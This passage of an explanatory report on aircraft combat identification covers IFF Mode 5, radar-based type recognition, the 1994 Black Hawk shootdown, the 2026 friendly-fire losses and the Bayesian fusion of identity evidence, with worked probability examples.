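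McCarthy (2013), in *A System Theoretic Safety Analysis of Friendly Fire Prevention*, focuses more on how the aircraft, battery and headquarters worked together than on the part that failed. He derives two requirements from the same events, and neither inquiry's summary states them as directly. A force needs another way to identify an aircraft when the main one fails, and a way to stop an attack on friendly forces after launch.

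### What Mode 5 added

Mode 4 was already due to be replaced when the Tornado was lost. The Joint Chiefs of Staff had ordered a new system in 1995, and NATO made that system, Mode 5, its standard in 2002. Its codes change every few seconds according to the time of day. It has a longer range than Mode 4, and its replies can include the aircraft's position, which should make them easier to match to the right track. The transponder also waits for a random interval before replying, so that replies from aircraft flying close together don't overlap.

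For a pilot about to approve a shot, the most important change is a last challenge sent just before firing, which the Pentagon calls Lethal Interrogation. A friendly pilot who wants to stay hidden can leave the transponder in standby, so that it does not reply to routine challenges, but it will still reply to this one. *Mark XIIA Mode 5 IFF*, a 2014 assessment by the Pentagon's operational testing office (DOT&E), describes Lethal Interrogation as a final attempt to get a valid reply.

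The last challenge helps only friends whose equipment works. In the example where 80 percent of friends reply and 19 are silent, suppose that 15 of the 19 are in standby and 4 have faults. After the last challenge, only those 4 and the 5 enemies are still silent. The chance that a silent aircraft is hostile rises from 21 to 56 percent, but nearly half of the silent aircraft are still friends. If ZG710's transponder had no power, the last challenge would not have saved it.

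Early test equipment had problems with false targets and swapped tracks, but the Navy's operational test in October and November 2011 went better. DOT&E's 2012 report, *Mark XIIA IFF*, found Mode 5 a significant improvement on Mode 4, although bad weather cut the test short. No hardware or software failed, but users had difficulty loading the cryptographic keys, and an aircraft without the right key cannot answer a Mode 5 interrogation. DOT&E also warned that poor integration with Aegis, the air defense system on Navy warships, could lead to wrong decisions to fire.

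A larger trial followed in June 2013 off the American East Coast, with equipment from American and European manufacturers. In its 2013 report, also titled *Mark XIIA IFF*, DOT&E wrote that aircraft flew 272 of the 294 planned sorties and that preliminary results showed no new Mode 5 deficiencies. The final assessment found that the equipment on F-15s, F-16s, E-2C early-warning aircraft and several other types worked together. The F-22 was not among them, but a 2013 test is a poor guide to what it carries now.

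The same assessment was less favorable to the systems on the ground and at sea. Patriot and Aegis both had problems sending Mode 5 questions, and both needed to get better at using the last challenge. So ten years after a Patriot battery shot down a silent Tornado, Patriot still could not fully use the feature meant to prevent such mistakes. The Aegis ship could not take part at first because the published instructions for switching on its interrogator were wrong. Some command systems also could not pass Mode 5 identifications over Link 16 because they used different versions of the message standard.

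None of the three reports gives the share of friendly aircraft that reply, which the calculation above depends on. In fiscal 2018, all of the Pentagon's Mode 5 development and integration programs were still on DOT&E's oversight list, and it planned to declare Mode 5 fully operational in fiscal 2020. NATO withdrew its certification of Mode 4 on June 30, 2020, but in early 2022 it would not predict when every member would have finished the change to Mode 5. The equipment is also still changing. *BAE Systems' New IFF System Moves Toward F-16 Integration* (D'Urso, 2026) reports that in October 2026 a new combined interrogator and transponder for the F-16 had passed certification on its own and was about to begin testing on the aircraft.

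Friendly fire also continues to bring down aircraft. An American F-16 crashed near Iran on December 4, 2026, and Aviation Week's *Friendly Fire Caused U.S. Air Force F-16 Crash Near Iran* (2026) attributes the loss to friendly fire. *Air Force F-16 downed by US aircraft* (Phillips, 2026) reports that the US military blamed "incorrect targeting" by another American aircraft. That could mean an IFF failure or many other mistakes, so the loss isn't yet evidence for or against Mode 5.

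With an uncrewed wingman, someone also has to decide which aircraft sends the last challenge. Interrogators are more complex and expensive than transponders, and in the early 1990s many fighters carried only a transponder. If a wingman has no interrogator, the F-22 or the early-warning aircraft must send the challenge for it, at the right moment and in the right direction. The pilot who approves the shot then needs to know whether the target did not answer the last challenge or whether no one sent it. A display that shows only "no reply" would not distinguish these cases.

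## Recognizing an aircraft that does not reply

If the aircraft 70 kilometers from the wingmen doesn't answer even when the last challenge is sent correctly, the pilot can learn more about it only from what it reflects, what it emits and how it flies. Engineers call recognition from such evidence non-cooperative, because the target does nothing to help. Unlike IFF, it can identify enemies as well as friends.

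Most of the methods identify an aircraft's type, such as F-16 or Boeing 737, but two countries can fly the same type. In the 1991 Gulf War, Iraq, France and Kuwait all had the Mirage F1. If 40 friendly and 10 enemy aircraft of one type are flying, the chance that any one of them is an enemy is only 20 percent, even if software recognizes the type perfectly. Knowing an aircraft's nationality doesn't establish its pilot's intent either, since an enemy fighter may be attacking, going home or defecting.

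### Engine blades

Early radar operators noticed that an aircraft's propellers changed its echo in a characteristic way. Jet engines have a similar effect, called jet engine modulation. Radar waves enter the air intake and bounce off the spinning blades of the fan or compressor. A blade moving toward the radar slightly raises the frequency of the echo, and a blade moving away lowers it. Because the blades pass at a steady rate, the echo gains evenly spaced extra frequencies on either side of the main one.

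The spacing of the extra frequencies equals the number of blades times the rotation rate. A fan with 30 blades turning 150 times a second gives a spacing of 4,500 hertz. A fan with 25 blades turning 180 times a second gives the same spacing, so the computer also has to estimate the rotation rate. It can do this, for example, from fainter lines that small differences between the blades produce. Once it has a blade count, it can look for a matching engine in a library.

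Identifying the engine does not always identify the aircraft, however. According to *Who Goes There*, the Office of Technology Assessment's 1993 report on fratricide, some American F-16s had a General Electric engine and others had a modified version of the Pratt & Whitney engine from the F-15. The Boeing 757 airliner and the C-17 military transport also shared an engine. The method should at least separate fighters from transports, because fighter engines have smaller, faster fans.

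The radar must also be able to see the blades, which it can when the target approaches roughly head-on but not when the target flies across its path. Some stealthy aircraft have curved intake ducts that hide the blades even from the front.

### The profile of the echo

A simple radar pulse that lasts a microsecond is about 300 meters long, so the echoes from the nose and tail of a fighter overlap almost completely and the aircraft appears as a single blob. A high-resolution radar can tell two reflecting points apart if their distances from the radar differ by at least *c*/2*B*, where *c* is the speed of light and *B* is the bandwidth, the range of frequencies in the pulse. With a bandwidth of 320 megahertz, the minimum difference is 47 centimeters.

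A 19-meter-long aircraft seen from the front then fills about 40 slices. The nose, intakes, wing roots and tail each reflect strongly, so the strength of the echo rises and falls from slice to slice. The resulting curve is called a high-resolution range profile. A computer compares it with a library of profiles of known aircraft and picks the closest match.

The profile depends heavily on the viewing angle, and even small changes in angle matter. If an aircraft with a 13.6-meter wingspan, like the F-22, turns two degrees, one wingtip moves a full slice closer to the radar relative to the other. A library with one profile for every two degrees, all the way around the aircraft and through 40 degrees of elevation, would need 3,600 profiles for each aircraft type. Fuel tanks and missiles under the wings also change the profile.

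An air force can measure its own aircraft from every side but can rarely do the same with an enemy's, so engineers fill the gaps with computer models. They also have to keep secret which features the recognition software relies on. *Who Goes There* warned that an enemy who knew these features could suppress or alter them, and concluded that the United States could not share the software with all its allies. Coalition partners may therefore differ in how well they can recognize the same aircraft.

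### Emissions, heat and behavior

A receiver can identify an aircraft's radar from its frequency, the shape of its pulses and how often they repeat. It can often do this from very far away, because the signal travels only one way, and without revealing itself. If only one type of aircraft carries that radar, identifying the radar identifies the aircraft type. The way the radar is used can also hint at intent. If it stops searching and follows a single aircraft, its operator may be preparing to shoot.

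Identifying an aircraft by its radar signals fails if the pilot keeps the radar off, and it can mislead if the radar has settings that its owner has never used in peacetime. It also can't distinguish between the aircraft of two countries that bought the same radar. *Who Goes There* raises the theoretical possibility of provoking a silent aircraft into transmitting, for example by seeming to threaten it. But a friendly pilot who felt threatened might also turn on the radar, and the aircraft would then look more hostile than before.

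Infrared cameras form an image from an aircraft's heat, day or night. Suppose each pixel covers 50 microradians, or 3.5 meters at a distance of 70 kilometers. An aircraft 19 meters long covers about five pixels from the side and fewer from the front, too few to show much of its shape. If recognition takes 12 pixels, the aircraft has to come within about 32 kilometers. That is about five times as far as the unaided eye can recognize an aircraft, but cloud can block the camera's view, and national markings may not show up in infrared at all.

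The way an aircraft flies can rule out some identities. No airliner flies at three times the speed of sound, and no fighter flies for an hour at the speed of a helicopter. Behavior is also evidence of intent, but it is ambiguous. A pilot hurrying home and a pilot starting an attack may both descend quickly toward an air base. The Tornado in 2003 met the Patriot's criteria for an anti-radiation missile while it was coming in to land.

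An unbroken track from takeoff is still the best evidence of an aircraft's nationality available from a distance. In 1993 the U.S. military services agreed that no single measurement would be enough to identify an enemy.

### Types that are missing from the library

In recent research, neural networks have largely replaced hand-built rules for comparing an echo with a library. Researchers train a network on many examples of each aircraft type, then test it on examples not used in training. In the simplest test, called closed-set, every aircraft belongs to one of the types in the training data, and the network always picks one of those types. If it was trained only on the F-16, the F-22 and the Russian Tu-160 bomber, it will label a French Rafale as one of the three.

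A force may meet unfamiliar types of aircraft, so the network must also be able to return "unknown". *Multi-Domain Supervised Contrastive Learning for UAV Radio-Frequency Open-Set Recognition* (2025) defines this harder task, called open-set recognition, for the radio signals of drones. The software must correctly name the types in its training data and label everything else unknown.

*Incremental Learning-Based Open-Set Classification of Unknown UAVs via RF Signal Semantics* (2026) describes one way to recognize a drone from its radio signals. A neural network turns each signal into a list of numbers, which works like a position on a map. Signals from the same type of drone form a cluster. The computer measures a new signal's distance from every cluster, allowing for how widely each one spreads. It accepts the nearest type if the distance is less than the average for that type plus three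 standard deviations. Otherwise it labels the drone unknown.

If the distances follow a normal distribution, this boundary should keep at least 99.7 percent of the signals from a known type. This figure does not measure the accuracy of the whole method, because it doesn't account for how often the software accepts an unknown type as a known one. A new drone whose signal resembles that of a known type will fall inside that type's cluster, and the software will misidentify it. Shrinking the boundary would exclude more unknown drones, but the software would also reject more known ones.

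The label "unknown" also covers many kinds of aircraft. *Physics-Informed Generative Augmentation for Open-Set UAV Classification* (2026) describes a method that groups the rejected drones by how their moving parts alter the radar echo, the same effect as jet engine modulation. A force could then recognize a new drone it had met before without knowing whose it was. To the pilot of the F-22, an aircraft missing from the library is unidentified, whether it is a new enemy fighter or an ally's jet that was never added.

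These three studies concern drones, which are a different problem from a fighter 70 kilometers away that may be transmitting nothing. Work on the range profiles of aircraft is closer to the pilot's situation, but an enemy can interfere with those profiles. A jammer can mask the echo with noise, or record the radar's pulse and play it back to create false peaks in the profile.

In *JointHRRP-Net*, Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2026) built a network for this case at China's National University of Defense Technology. It separates each profile into a part mostly from the aircraft and a part mostly from the jamming, then identifies both. It recognized aircraft better than the comparison methods across a range of noise and jamming levels, and what it had learned still helped to reject unknown types.

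A network that beats its rivals under heavy jamming may still make many mistakes. Zhao and colleagues also generated the jamming from equations for four kinds of jammer, in 15 combinations, and an enemy can use other kinds. Their test is still harsher than most. They note that earlier methods usually assumed a clean or mildly disturbed echo, and that researchers had mostly tested the rejection of unknown types under the same easy conditions.

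Such tests may simulate the aircraft as well as the jamming. *Robust HRRP Recognition under Interrupted Sampling Repeater Jamming* (2025) uses simulation software to produce all its profiles of six military aircraft: the F-16, F-22, B-2, E-2D, Tu-160 and An-71, a Soviet early-warning aircraft that never entered service. Its measured echoes come from five types of airliner. The hardest test uses six jamming settings that were not in the network's training data, but the aircraft are the same, so it does not measure how well the network handles new aircraft.

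The mix of aircraft is also unrealistic. The simulated data contain 3,801 samples of every type, but a real sky may hold far more friendly aircraft than enemies. Suppose the software recognizes 98 percent of enemy fighters and mistakes 2 percent of friendly ones for enemies. In a test with equal numbers of each, 2 percent of the fighters it labels as enemies are actually friendly, but that share rises to about half when there are 50 friendly fighters for every enemy.

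Published results are therefore weak evidence of how well the software in a real fighter performs. It may do better than the public research, because air forces have measured many more military aircraft than universities have, or worse, because identifying aircraft is harder in combat than in a test set. Air forces keep the libraries and the error rates secret, and even the pilot who reads "hostile" on the display may not know the error rates.

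### The Black Hawk shootdown of 1994

Given these weaknesses, a commander may prefer to have the pilot identify the aircraft by sight. On April 14, 1994, two American F-15 pilots made such a visual check over northern Iraq, and then shot down two US Army Black Hawk helicopters with 26 people aboard.

The fighters and the helicopters belonged to the same operation, Provide Comfort, which protected Iraq's Kurds and kept Iraqi aircraft out of the airspace north of the 36th parallel. The Black Hawks were taking American, British, French and Turkish officers, Kurdish representatives and an American political adviser from Zakhu to Irbil. The F-15s were assigned to sweep the zone with radar before any other aircraft entered it.

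The F-15 pilots did not know the helicopters were already there. The day's air tasking order gave no flight times for them, only the words "as required", according to *Operation Provide Comfort* (1997), a review of the Air Force's investigation by GAO, the US Congress's auditor. The helicopters were also on a different radio frequency, so their crews could not hear the F-15 pilots talking about them.

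An AWACS early-warning aircraft over Turkey was controlling the flights, and its crew knew that the Black Hawks had left Zakhu and were heading east. According to The Virginian-Pilot, when the lead F-15 pilot reported a radar contact, a controller answered "clean there", meaning the AWACS radar showed nothing at that spot. The fighters reported the contact again a few minutes later, and the controller answered "hits there", the term for a plain radar echo.

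By then the AWACS was receiving IFF replies from the helicopters. Stars and Stripes (1994) reported that the AWACS tapes clearly showed the replies at the position the pilots had given, and that a controller who had noticed them should have said "paints there". That call might have stopped the attack. The replies were intermittent at first, then continuous for two minutes. During the last two minutes before the shots, the fighters and helicopters were too close together on the screens for the crew to tell them apart.

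The president of the Air Force's accident board found no evidence that the controllers had noticed or recognized the replies. He also wrote, in an opinion reprinted in GAO's *Review of USAF Investigation of Fratricide Incident*, that the commander of the AWACS mission crew had flown only once in the previous three months and was not currently qualified. The controllers also believed that the helicopters were not really part of the air operation, and they did not routinely follow them.

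#### The IFF attempts

The F-15 pilots questioned the helicopters in Mode 1 and Mode 4. Mode 1 had one code for inside the no-fly zone and another for outside, and the Black Hawks were still using the outside code. Other Black Hawk pilots said they routinely did the same and nobody had told them it was wrong.

GAO concluded that the accident board's president was mistaken in attributing the missing Mode 1 reply to a wrong code. The lead pilot described four attempts to get a reply, and on two of them his settings should have displayed any reply in Mode 1 or Mode 2 (a military mode with a separate code for each aircraft), whatever the code. The AWACS was receiving replies in both modes at about that time. An Air Force task force that studied the equipment could not explain why the F-15s did not receive them.

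On the day of the shootdown, the lead pilot said that his first Mode 4 attempt had produced a positive reply. Nine days later he testified that the reply had lasted only a second, and he attributed it to a fault in the system. If the reply was real, his display had briefly and correctly shown that the aircraft was friendly, and he discounted it.

Investigators never found out why there was no lasting Mode 4 reply. The lead aircraft's interrogator passed its tests. The second F-15's interrogator could send a Mode 4 signal but could not display the test set's Mode 4 replies. One helicopter's transponder was destroyed. The other's had been switched on, but investigators could not tell from its remains whether it had been fully working.

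#### The visual pass

Because the pilots got no lasting reply, the rules required them to identify the helicopters by eye. The lead pilot flew past once at 450 knots, about 1,000 feet to the side of the helicopters and 500 feet above them. He told GAO that his look lasted "between 3 and 4 seconds". His F-15 covered roughly 700 to 900 meters in that time.

The F-15 pilot saw the helicopter from above and only briefly. Distance was a lesser problem, since at its closest the F-15 was about 340 meters away, where a 15-meter fuselage spans some 150 arcminutes, about 15 times the size at which a shape might first become recognizable. The Black Hawks carried external fuel tanks on stub wings, and the Hind, a Soviet-built helicopter that Iraq flew, carries weapons in the same place. The accident board filmed a re-creation of the encounter, and its president concluded that the pilots probably could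 not have seen the helicopters' markings.

The lead pilot saw no Iraqi flag and no hostile behavior. He judged only the helicopters' type by sight, and he misidentified them as Hinds. He assumed that they were Iraqi because they were in the middle of Iraq, though he later acknowledged that Hinds there could have been Syrian or Iranian.

He then asked his wingman, the pilot of the second F-15, to confirm that they were Hinds. The wingman had passed farther from the helicopters and looked at them for two to three seconds. He could not identify them, but instead of saying so he answered "Tally two".

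The wingman later said the call meant only that he could see two helicopters. The lead pilot took it to mean that he had seen two Hinds. The accident board thought this reading was reasonable and listed the wingman's failure to correct it among the causes. A military judge who examined the charges against the wingman thought it more likely that the lead pilot had announced the attack before the wingman's call, in which case the call played no part in the decision.

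About two minutes after the pass, the lead pilot fired a missile at the rear helicopter. The wingman fired at the front one on the lead pilot's instruction, and everyone aboard both helicopters died.

#### Why nobody stopped it

The airborne command element, an officer aboard the AWACS, had the authority to stop fighters from attacking. Written orders required pilots to report to him whenever they intercepted an unidentified aircraft, to slow things down and give headquarters time to check. The F-15 pilots did not call him. He knew about the intercept anyway but did not step in, because he was considering whether the helicopters might be bait for an Iraqi trap and did not think the pilots had committed to an attack. He testified that the speed of the attack surprised him.

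The fighters had no need to hurry. The mission director said they could have flown back to Turkey, refueled, and still caught the helicopters before they crossed the 36th parallel. Some commanders blamed the haste on poor discipline and a rivalry with F-16 pilots, two of whom were due in the zone 10 to 15 minutes after the F-15s. But the lead pilot said he kept his look short because he was worried about fire from the ground, flying into the ground, and other aircraft. GAO wrote that it was hard to predict whether a call to the command element would have changed the outcome.

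The pilots' expectations probably mattered as much as what they saw. Suppose, for illustration, that a Hind is five times as likely as another helicopter to look like a Hind in a three-second pass. A pilot who already believes that any helicopter in the area is 90 percent likely to be Iraqi will be 98 percent sure after the pass. A pilot who knows that two Black Hawks are flying nearby might start with odds of 20 to 1 against a Hind, and after the same glance the chance of a Hind would be only 20 percent. The AWACS crew had the information that Black Hawks were in the area.

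A court-martial acquitted the AWACS crew's senior director, the only officer tried. The two pilots received letters of reprimand, and the Air Force later barred them from flying duties for three years. Commanders put the helicopters' flight times in the daily order, gave the helicopter crews radios that could reach the fighters, and required every aircraft to pass a Mode 4 check before entering the zone. Ground crews painted white stripes on the Black Hawks' rotor blades. The stripes made the helicopters easier to recognize by eye, while the other changes made it less likely that a pilot would have to rely on a glance.

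An uncrewed wingman could help with part of this problem. The lead pilot kept his look short because of the dangers to himself. A drone with a camera could fly slower, stay longer and make a second pass without putting a pilot at risk. "We should have taken another pass," the second F-15 pilot told GAO. But the person watching the camera's picture would still interpret it based on what the controllers had or had not passed on.

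### Kuwait and Hormuz, 2026

American forces have lost aircraft to friendly fire at least twice in the war with Iran that began in February 2026. Investigators have not published how the mistake happened in either case.

Three American F-15Es went down over Kuwait at 7:03 a.m. local time on March 2. All six crew members ejected safely. *Three U.S. F-15s Involved in Friendly Fire Incident in Kuwait; Pilots Safe* (2026), a statement from the American command for the Middle East (CENTCOM), attributed the losses to "Kuwaiti air defenses" during attacks by Iranian aircraft, ballistic missiles and drones.

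The shooter may have been another fighter, although that phrase suggests missiles fired from the ground. The Wall Street Journal, citing three people familiar with initial reports, wrote that a single Kuwaiti F/A-18 had fired three missiles and brought down all three aircraft (reported in Rogoway 2026, *Kuwaiti F/A-18 Hornet Responsible For Shooting Down Three USAF F-15E Strike Eagles*). Air & Space Forces Magazine's sources also pointed to at least one Kuwaiti fighter, according to AVweb's *Kuwaiti F/A-18 Suspected in Downing of Three U.S. F-15Es*. In June, Binnie (2026) still described the single-F/A-18 account as uncorroborated in *Iranian F-5 pilots claim credit for Kuwaiti friendly fire shootdowns*.

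The range of the shots is also uncertain. Rogoway inferred from the damage to one F-15E and the survival of all the crews that the missiles may have been small heat-seeking ones fired from behind. Pilots normally use such missiles at short range, so if he is right, the Kuwaiti pilot may have been close enough to see the aircraft. But this is an outside expert's guess from pictures and early reports.

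On June 17, three Iranian pilots said on state television that they had bombed an American base in Kuwait in two F-5s, flying below 50 feet, and that the raid had confused the Kuwaitis into shooting at the F-15Es. Confusion is plausible, since the American statement also mentions Iranian aircraft, but the pilots had an obvious interest in claiming credit and could hardly have known what the Kuwaitis saw on their displays. In October, the Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Aircraft Combat Losses in Operation Epic Fury* (2026) still listed the three F-15Es as lost to friendly fire, without naming a shooter or a cause.

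Even less is known about the F-16 that crashed near the Strait of Hormuz on December 4. Slayton (2026) reports in *F-16 that crashed in Strait of Hormuz went down after ‘incorrect targeting’* that the command's finding of "incorrect targeting by another U.S. aircraft" is preliminary and that a full investigation is under way. The crash followed several Iranian drone and missile threats to ships and American forces. The pilot ejected and is in good condition.

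Associated Press' *US military says F-16 went down in the Mideast after 'incorrect targeting'* (2026) reports that the Pentagon's chief spokesman announced that the department would now use "incorrect targeting" in place of "friendly fire" for any engagement of American or allied forces by their own side. The phrase does not identify a cause, though it sounds as if someone had picked the wrong track or entered the wrong coordinates. As of December 6, the military had not made clear whether a weapon had hit the F-16.

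## Combining the evidence into one identity

The evidence about the aircraft 70 kilometers from the wingmen may now include a missing IFF reply, a radar echo that resembles an enemy type, and a takeoff point that an early-warning crew noted half an hour ago. The pilot normally sees one symbol with one label. To produce it, fusion software first works out which reports belong to the same aircraft, then combines their evidence into an identity.

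### Matching reports to aircraft

Engineers call the matching step "association." The software compares each new report with the track's predicted position, as it does when building a track from one radar's echoes. If the combined error is typically 200 meters, a gap of 250 meters suggests the same aircraft, while a gap of 2 kilometers almost certainly means a different one.

Signals from a receiver that picks up radar transmissions are harder to match to an aircraft, because the receiver often measures only a direction. An error of one degree shifts the estimated line by about 1.2 kilometers at a range of 70 kilometers, and the transmitting aircraft could be anywhere along that line. If a friendly fighter is in front of an enemy one, the software may attach the enemy's radar signal to the friend. It could then label the friendly fighter hostile even if the rest of the calculation is correct.

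*Bayesian Multi-sensor Data Fusion for Target Identification* (Bodenmüller, 2018) describes how Airbus identification software matches reports to tracks. The software may average several attempts at a match, but it then usually decides yes or no on whether the report counts. If no existing track fits, it starts a new one. It can give a doubtful match less weight in the later calculation.

### Bayes' rule

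The usual tool for combining the reports is Bayes' rule, a formula for revising a probability when new evidence arrives. In its odds form it takes one multiplication:

*odds of hostile after the evidence = odds before × (chance of the evidence if hostile ÷ chance of the evidence if friendly)*

The fraction in brackets is the likelihood ratio. When both kinds of aircraft produce a piece of evidence equally often, the ratio is one and the evidence does not change the probability of either identity.

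The table applies the rule to the approaching aircraft, using illustrative numbers that don't describe any real sensor. It starts with 5 hostile aircraft in every 100 and uses the multiplier for silence from the earlier IFF example. The radar reports a match with an enemy type for 90 percent of hostile aircraft and 5 percent of friendly ones, so the multiplier for a match is 18.

| Evidence | Multiplier | Odds of hostile | Chance of hostile |
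|---|---|---|---|
| None yet | – | 1 to 19 | 5% |
| No IFF reply | 20 | 20 to 19 | 51% |
| Radar match with an enemy type | 18 | 360 to 19 | 95% |

A count of aircraft gives the same result. Of 2,000 aircraft, 100 are hostile and 1,900 are friendly. All 100 hostile aircraft and 95 of the friendly ones don't reply. The radar then matches 90 of the silent hostile aircraft and about 5 of the silent friendly ones, so about 5 of the 95 aircraft that fail both tests are friendly.

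Multiplying the ratios is correct only if a friend that fails one test is no more likely than other friends to fail the other. That assumption is reasonable for a broken transponder, since the fault doesn't alter the radar echo. But an ally might fly Russian-built fighters with an older, incompatible IFF system. Its aircraft wouldn't reply, and they would also match an enemy type. If half of all silent friends produced a match for this reason, the radar's multiplier would fall from 18 to 1.8, and the chance that the aircraft is hostile would fall from 95 percent to 65 percent.

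### NATO's process for choosing a label

NATO has standardized a method based on Bayes' rule so that different countries' systems can combine their evidence in the same way. *STANAG 4162* (2009), an edition since replaced, calls it the identification data combining process.

In Bodenmüller's account, the process starts with a table for each kind of source, showing how often the source makes each possible report for each kind of object. For the radar in the example, the row for "matches an enemy type" would contain 90 percent and 5 percent. When a report arrives, the software looks up its row, known as a likelihood vector. If two radars of the same kind report on one track, the software multiplies their rows together.

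Rows from different kinds of source aren't directly comparable, because IFF separates aircraft with a working transponder and the right key from those without, while the radar separates aircraft types. A second table therefore converts each row into common categories, such as own, enemy and non-aligned forces, each divided into civil and military. This table can record that an ally flies the enemy's type of fighter. The software can also switch to a different version of the table, for example when someone is jamming the radar.

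The software compares the translated rows in pairs and alerts the operator if two sources point strongly to different categories. It multiplies all the rows together and then applies the prior odds to get a probability for every category. These prior odds, called the "force mix ratio", are the share of each category that planners expect in the area.

To turn these probabilities into a label, the software uses a loss table, which lists how harmful each label would be for each kind of aircraft. For each label, it multiplies each loss by the probability of that kind of aircraft and adds up the results. It then recommends the label with the lowest total. Suppose labeling a friend "hostile" has a loss of 100, "suspect" 5 and "unknown" 1. Labeling an enemy "hostile" has a loss of 0, "suspect" 10 and "unknown" 30.

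| Evidence so far | Chance of hostile | Expected loss from "unknown" | Expected loss from "suspect" | Expected loss from "hostile" | Recommended label |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None yet | 5% | 2 | 5 | 95 | Unknown |
| No IFF reply | 51% | 16 | 8 | 49 | Suspect |
| No IFF reply and a radar match | 95% | 29 | 10 | 5 | Hostile |

With these losses, the label changes from suspect to hostile at about 90 percent. Tracks at 91 percent and 99.9 percent then have the same symbol on the display, although the first is about 90 times as likely to be a friend. The pilot can tell from the symbol that the evidence is marginal only if it flickers between the two labels, as it may when the track is close to the threshold.

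The label also depends on how serious the commander considers each possible error. If the loss assigned to labeling a friend hostile is 300 points instead of 100, the threshold rises to about 97 percent, and the aircraft at 95 percent stays suspect. Bodenmüller explains that a force needs separate loss tables for different situations, such as when peace gives way to tension or a target enters a self-defense zone. A symbol can therefore change from suspect to hostile without any new evidence about whose aircraft it is, and to the pilot this would look the same as a change caused by new evidence.

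Stroscher and Schneider (2000), in *Comprehensive Approach to Improve Identification Capabilities*, tested the process in a German air defense control center with both simulated and live data. They found that imprecise prior odds caused no serious trouble as long as the sources were well understood and informative, and that the software reliably detected contradictory reports. They also warned that live data differ from what a sensor's specifications suggest, so engineers can set the probabilities properly only after long tests. Stroscher and Schneider had helped develop the standard, and published no error rates.

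### One report counted twice

Fusion software can make the evidence look stronger than it is by counting the same observation twice. Suppose one wingman's radar produces the match with an enemy type. The wingman sends the match to the F-22, where the software uses it to reach 95 percent. The wingman also sends it to the early-warning aircraft, which adds the enemy type to its own track and shares that track over the data link. When the F-22 receives the track a few seconds later, its software multiplies the odds by 18 again if it treats the enemy type as a new observation.

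Counting the same radar report again raises the odds that the aircraft is hostile from 360:19 to 6,480:19, and the probability from 95 to 99.7 percent, with no new evidence. In the count of 2,000 aircraft, the same 90 enemies and 5 friends still match, because a friend that the radar mistook for an enemy the first time will match again whenever the report is repeated. The apparent risk that the aircraft is friendly falls from 1 in 20 to about 1 in 340, but the real risk is unchanged.

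This can change the label as well as the number. Under the stricter loss table, which assigns a 300-point loss to a false hostile, the aircraft should stay suspect at 95 percent, but the software would recommend hostile at 99.7 percent. The pilot would see a symbol change color and perhaps a note that two sources agree, but could not tell from the display that both sources are the same radar.

In *Bayesian Sensor Fusion for Minimum-Cost I.D. Declaration*, Ralston (1999) notes that information from a network may reflect earlier observations by a similar sensor. For simplicity, however, he assumes in his calculations that all sources are independent, and he leaves partial dependence for later research. The 2009 edition of NATO's standard has a chapter on combining dependent sources.

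One remedy is to attach the origin to every report, so that software can recognize one it has already used. When the origin is missing, the software can count the stronger of two similar reports and ignore the other. This prevents double counting but discards some real evidence. If a second radar did observe the aircraft, and it misidentifies half of the friendly aircraft that the first one misidentifies, its match multiplies the odds by 1.8, and the correct probability is about 97 percent.

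### Wrong assumptions about the sky and the sensors

As with IFF silence alone, the result depends on the prior odds. In the example, the missing reply and the radar match together multiply the odds that the aircraft is hostile by 360. The chance that it is hostile is then 99 percent if one aircraft in five is hostile, 78 percent if one in 100 is, and 26 percent if one in 1,000 is.

The right prior probability that an aircraft is hostile can change within days. A force may enter a planning estimate before the first battle and then destroy most of the enemy's aircraft, after which the same evidence should yield a much lower probability that an aircraft is hostile. If nobody updates the prior, the display will look the same as before, but a larger share of its hostile symbols will be wrong.

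Ralston, who worked at the Institute for Defense Analyses, a research center that advises the Pentagon, describes a hypothetical system that combines IFF, radar recognition, a visual observer and a data network. Under the penalties he assumes for mistakes, the system needs a 90 percent chance that an aircraft is hostile before labeling it so. When 90 percent of aircraft are friendly, the best possible rule labels 13 percent of enemies and 0.06 percent of friends hostile. Most of the other enemies receive a weaker label, "unknown-assume enemy".

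When 99 percent of aircraft are friendly, the best rule is never to label anything hostile. Even if all four sources indicate that an aircraft is an enemy, Ralston's figures give only a 73 percent chance that it is. More sources help if they are independent. Ralston adds three: whether the aircraft follows the airspace rules, where it took off and whether it has done anything hostile. When the system is set to catch half of the enemies, these cut the share of friends labeled hostile from about 1 percent to 0.2 percent.

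The sensor probabilities can be as unreliable as the prior. A radar's performance depends on distance, height and viewing angle, and Ralston thinks it unlikely that anyone could measure every combination. He suggests that a panel of experts could estimate the missing figures in the meantime. This may be the best available option, but the result is sensitive to their estimates. If the radar mistakes 15 percent of friends for enemies instead of 5 percent, the chance of hostile in the worked example drops from 95 to 86 percent. That is below the 90 percent threshold, but software using the 5 percent figure would still show the aircraft as hostile.

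### Dempster–Shafer methods

Bayes' rule needs a prior even when nobody has a good basis for one. Dempster–Shafer theory, the main alternative, lets software assign some of the belief to "don't know". For a weak radar echo, it might assign 40 percent to "hostile" and 60 percent to "hostile or friendly", so the support for "hostile" is between 40 and 100 percent. A display that showed this range could distinguish a lack of evidence from evenly balanced evidence, which a single figure of 50 percent can't do.

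Dempster–Shafer theory can go badly wrong when sources conflict. *A Transferable Belief Model Approach to Combat Identification* (Farrell, 2022) uses a well-known example of two doctors who disagree on a diagnosis, which applies equally well to aircraft. Suppose one sensor gives 99 percent to an F-16 and 1 percent to a MiG-29, while another gives 99 percent to a Rafale and 1 percent to a MiG-29. Each sensor rules out the other's top candidate, so the MiG-29 is the only type left. Dempster–Shafer theory and Bayes' rule then both give the MiG-29 100 percent, although both sensors rated it very unlikely.

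Farrell recommends a variant that does not force the remaining belief to add up to 100 percent. It assigns 0.01 percent to the MiG-29 and 99.99 percent to "none of these", which could mean that the aircraft's type is not on the list or that one of the reports belongs to another aircraft. A display would show this as an unidentified aircraft or a conflict, either of which is better than a wrong identification shown with high confidence.

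Bayesian software can avoid most of the trouble if no sensor assigns zero probability to any possibility. If each sensor had allowed a 1 percent chance for the aircraft the other rated most likely, the MiG-29 would end up with about half a percent, and the F-16 and the Rafale would split the rest equally. So the choice between the two theories probably matters less than whether the inputs reflect the sensors' real uncertainty. Dempster–Shafer methods don't solve double counting either, because their standard rule also assumes that the sources are independent.

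### Tracks that cross, break or split

A fused identity can also be correct at first and wrong a minute later. Suppose an aircraft with a 95 percent chance of being hostile crosses the path of one with a 1 percent chance, so closely that the radar merges their echoes. If the software then mixes up the two aircraft, the hostile label moves to the friend. The display shows two symbols meeting and separating, just as it would if the labels were still correct.

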